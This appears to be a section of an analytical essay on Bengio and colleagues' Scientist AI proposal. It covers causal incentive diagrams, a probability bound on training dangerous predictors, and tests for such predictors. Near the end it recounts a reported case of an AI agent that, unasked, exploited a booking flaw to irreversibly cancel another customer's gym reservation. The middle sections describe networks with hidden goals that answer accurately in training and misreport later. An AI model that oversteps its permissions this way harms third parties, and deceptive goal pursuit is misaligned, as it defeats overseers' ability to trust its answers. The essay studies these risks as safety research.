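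A causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects, can show such incentives. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the system's output, through X, to its score. In one of their examples, a university predicts applicants' grades and scores the predictions for accuracy. No arrow leads from a prediction to a grade, so the predictor has no incentive to control grades, although its score depends on them.

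If the university offered tutoring to students with low predicted grades, the missing arrow from predictions to grades would appear, and the predictor could score better by making grades easier to predict. Scoring it only on old records would remove the arrow, because its predictions can't change those grades. LawZero's fixed dataset removes the arrow for its predictor in the same way.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) finds that intention requires the same kind of path. An agent can't intentionally cause an outcome that its decision doesn't influence or that doesn't affect its score. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, because the diagram leaves out the numbers that determine the incentive's strength.

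A missing path is better evidence, provided the diagram is complete. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user, rather than for real clicks. Changes in the user's opinions then no longer lie on a path to the score. But Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such models from past clicks, which may already reflect the effects of recommendations. If users reacted differently to recommendations, the click model would change, and so would the recommender trained on it. Everitt and colleagues had already warned that the click model must leave out such effects.

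Dividing a system in two can also hide the fact that it steers events. If a diagram treats the actor as part of the critic's environment, it shows no incentive for the critic to influence events, even though the actor and critic together clearly pursue reward. LawZero's split between predictor and outer code poses the same problem, so a diagram of the predictor alone can't show whether the whole system is agentic.

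### Agency as a matter of degree

Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a combination of affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. Affordances are the actions available to the system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, for example, while a language model with internet access can send email and run code. Goal-directedness is the tendency to favor some outcomes over others, and intelligence is the ability to learn and reason. They argue that removing any one of the three greatly reduces the danger. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

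Independence from consequences is relevant only to a predictor's goal-directedness, not to its intelligence or affordances. Even if a predictor's only affordance is returning a probability, how much it can do depends on who reads that probability, as with the newspaper's forecasts of a bank run. The three properties may also be hard to separate, since an intelligent system that can run code could start pursuing a goal as soon as a prompt supplied one.

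### Why training might not find a predictor that steers

Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that few of the networks between a random start and the posterior make them. They also argue that training without a signal about the effects of predictions does not directly favor those few networks.

They first choose a harmful event, such as an AI system escaping human oversight. They then compare the posterior odds of that event if people deploy the predictor behind its safety check with the odds if the system never answers anything. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it raises the log-odds by more than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of ln 2, for example, a predictor would be dangerous if it raised the risk from 0.1% to more than about 0.2%.

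In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors. This isn't enough on its own, because accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and training finds them. The 2026 paper therefore compares predictors only with others that have about the same loss. It sorts them into narrow loss bands and defines two quantities:

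- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band, at any step.

The safety bound is

P(dangerous predictor at step t) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof adds up the danger in each band. Write P₀ for probabilities before training and P_t for probabilities at step t. Then

P_t(dangerous) = Σ P_t(band) × P_t(dangerous given band)

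≤ Σ P_t(band) × C_bad × P₀(dangerous given band)

≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ P_t(band)

and the probabilities of the bands add up to 1. The second line uses the definition of C_bad, and the third replaces each band's initial share with the largest one. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training can make that share at most a thousand times larger, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

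Bengio and colleagues call the theorem algebraic once the limit on C_bad is assumed. That limit only has to be finite, so it can be enormous. If R_shell were 10⁻²⁰ and C_bad were 10²⁰, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out because every probability is at most 1.

The algebra doesn't involve consequences either. It would also hold for reinforcement learning, although C_bad might then be huge, because rewarding outcomes can lead training directly to the predictors that cause them. Consequence-invariance is a reason to expect a small C_bad. Without a signal about effects, training responds to things like errors and gradients, which could favor dangerous predictors only if they happened to correlate with danger. This argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't calculate C_bad for any actual training method.

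A simpler result in the paper needs no bound on C_bad. If training converges to the posterior, and the posterior is safe with the safety check in place, then the predictor is also safe in the limit. But real training stops before that limit, so the paper needs the bound.

### Ten thousand errors with one cause

The paper illustrates R_shell with a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. The harmful event is severe psychological harm to 100 users who were healthy at the start. Suppose that harming each user takes 100 replies that the predictor wrongly passes as safe, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is

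0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues warn that this calculation assumes independence, which the theorem does not, and that the 1% is only illustrative.

A neural network's errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same weights produce all its answers. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 has wrongly learned to treat growing dependence on a chatbot as a sign of recovery, and this mistake causes all 10,000 errors, while the other predictors make each error independently with probability 0.9%. Any given error still occurs in about 1% of predictors, but R_shell is now at least 1/1,000. If training made that share 100 times larger, a tenth of the predictors in the band would be dangerous.

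To address this, an appendix to the paper counts independent deviations from the posterior instead of individual errors. In its simplest model, a predictor's deviations form an arrow of fixed length that points in a random direction in a space with very many dimensions. Only a few of those dimensions matter for the harm, and a predictor is dangerous if an unusually large share of the arrow's squared length lies in them.

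Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, and danger requires ten times the expected share. If ten dimensions matter for the harm, fewer than one predictor in 10¹⁶ is dangerous. If only two matter, about one in 22,000 is. The protection therefore depends heavily on how many independent dimensions matter for the harm. These figures come from the exact distribution. The paper's shortcut formula reverses the two arguments of a divergence, so it can make danger look far rarer than it is.

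Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that danger may be much more common if the harmful errors lie in "flat" directions, where a predictor can move far from the posterior with little increase in loss. In the example with ten harmful dimensions, if squared errors in those dimensions were typically ten times as large as elsewhere, about 43% of predictors would exceed the same threshold.

Correlation can also help, because a mistake that causes 10,000 errors in use will probably cause errors during training too, where it raises the loss and can be corrected. Requiring a minimum weight for safety questions in training makes this more likely. But correlation helps little with situations that training rarely covers. Suppose safety questions have 1% of the weight, and one in a million of them involves the relevant kind of conversation. An extra log loss of 5 on those questions would add only 0.00000005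 to the average.

### Goals that training never rewarded

An inner optimizer is a trained network that itself searches for outputs that serve some goal. Training a network to predict people may encourage such searching, since a network that predicts chess players' moves well may do so by searching for good moves. Modeling a player's goal in this way isn't the same as having a goal. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised the further possibility that training could produce a network with a goal that its training objective never rewarded.

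This would not require any signal about effects. Suppose a network has such a goal and can work out that inaccurate answers would lead training to change it. It could answer accurately throughout training, then misreport later in a rare situation where misreporting served its goal. It would have the same loss on the training questions as an equally accurate predictor with no goal, so training would not favor the safe one.

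Bengio and colleagues reply that harmful answers require a coordinated pattern of departures from the posterior, whether they come from an inner optimizer or from ordinary errors, and they argue that such patterns are rare in every loss band. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions. When it reasons through sampled explanations, a hidden strategy should either show up in the explanations or make them inconsistent, which raises the loss. They concede that this check could miss beliefs the network never puts into words.

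Their counting argument seems weakest for inner optimizers, because a single goal could cause all 10,000 errors in the mental-health example. The safety case then depends on the machinery behind that goal being rare, however many errors it produces. Training may build much of this machinery anyway, because it helps the network model people who plan. The lack of memory also offers limited protection, since a network with the same goal in its weights could pursue it in every answer.

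On the other hand, a hidden goal doesn't help a network predict a fixed dataset, and the machinery for pursuing it uses capacity that could have improved the predictions. This is some reason to expect training to leave it out. Neither consideration is enough to put a number on C_bad.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about a paper on imitation learning, describes a method that limits what inner optimizers (which it calls "mesa-optimizers") can do, without assuming that dangerous predictors are rare. The system compares several plausible models and defers to a person when their probabilities disagree. For example, a person would decide if two models put the risk of a reply at 2% and a third put it at 40%. A corrupted model then can't determine the answer alone, as long as the system also uses a sound one. Ordinary deep learning doesn't provide this protection because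 it produces a single network.

### Searching for dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test their claim that R_shell is small. Engineers would train many predictors from different random starting points, group them by loss, and have testers search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous predictors in one group would count against the claim. If the search covered only trained predictors, a large C_bad could also explain the result.

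They also suggest a test aimed at C_bad. The test would compare predictors with similar loss and check whether gradients, remaining errors or the state of the training algorithm can identify the ones that are dangerous by a proxy measure. If so, training may be able to favor dangerous predictors by accident.

These tests can refute the safety claim much more easily than they can support it. If researchers examined 300 predictors and found none dangerous, the true share of dangerous predictors could still be about 1%. To support a share below one in a million, they would have to examine about three million predictors and find none dangerous. Random networks almost never have a low loss, so measuring R_shell in the low-loss bands would require special sampling methods. The paper suggests borrowing some from statistical physics. The definition of danger also uses the exact posterior, which is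 generally impossible to compute.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither?

The table applies the tests to several systems, with "agentic" again meaning that a system chooses outputs because of their outcomes.

| System | Does it pass a test for ignoring consequences? | Is it agentic? |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior from the ten clinic records | Yes | No |
| Program trained by trial and error to maximize recoveries | No | Yes |
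| Planner with fixed beliefs about nurse visits | Yes | Yes |
| Network with a hidden goal, trained toward a posterior | Yes, its training target does | Yes |
| Newspaper forecaster retrained on the bank runs that follow its forecasts | No | No |
| Untrained random network | No, it almost certainly fails the symmetry test | No |
| Forecaster that deliberately keeps the marker near 0 | Yes, it can pass the symmetry test | Yes |

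Independence from consequences does not by itself make a system non-agentic, as the planner and the network with a hidden goal show. Offline reinforcement learning is another counterexample, for the same reason as the planner.

The newspaper example shows that independence from consequences also isn't necessary for a predictor to be non-agentic. Retraining leads to a different forecast if readers respond differently, but it never favors a forecast because of the response that forecast causes. The random network and the forecaster that keeps the marker near 0 show that passing LawZero's symmetry test is neither necessary nor sufficient for being non-agentic.

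LawZero's broader rule against rewarding effects would exclude training the planner to maximize the recoveries it expects, but it does not exclude a goal that arises by accident or comes from a prompt.

### Honest answers that do harm

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount an ABC News report about an Australian who was fourth on the waitlist for a gym class and asked an AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was canceling a reservation. It tested this by removing the first person on the waitlist, which moved its user to third. The user had not asked for this and told the agent to undo it, but the agent could not restore the reservation.

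A system built around a non-agentic predictor could do the same thing. Suppose its outer code were written to move the user up the list, and its definition of harm did not cover other people's reservations. The code could query the predictor about which request would work, receive an honest answer and cancel the same reservation. The other customer would still lose the place, even though the predictor had no goal.

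Honest answers can also be wrong. Lu and Bengio describe using the predictor to check a software patch before a system installs it. The predictor would estimate the chances that the patch fixes the flaw, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness. If it put the risk of an interruption at 2% when the true risk was 20%, the outer code might approve a patch that shut down a hospital's records. The safety bound does not cover such honest mistakes, or hazards that the posterior misses.

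Even accurate checks on single answers may not be enough. If every released answer could raise the log-odds of harm by up to 0.1, and these increases added up, 100 answers could multiply the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore separately assume that the posterior stays within a risk limit for the whole deployment.

Lu and Bengio recommend combining Scientist AI with other safeguards, including limits on permissions, independent verification, human review and monitoring that the agent cannot influence. Some of these work whether or not the AI has goals. For example, the gym's booking system could have prevented the cancellation by checking who owned the reservation.
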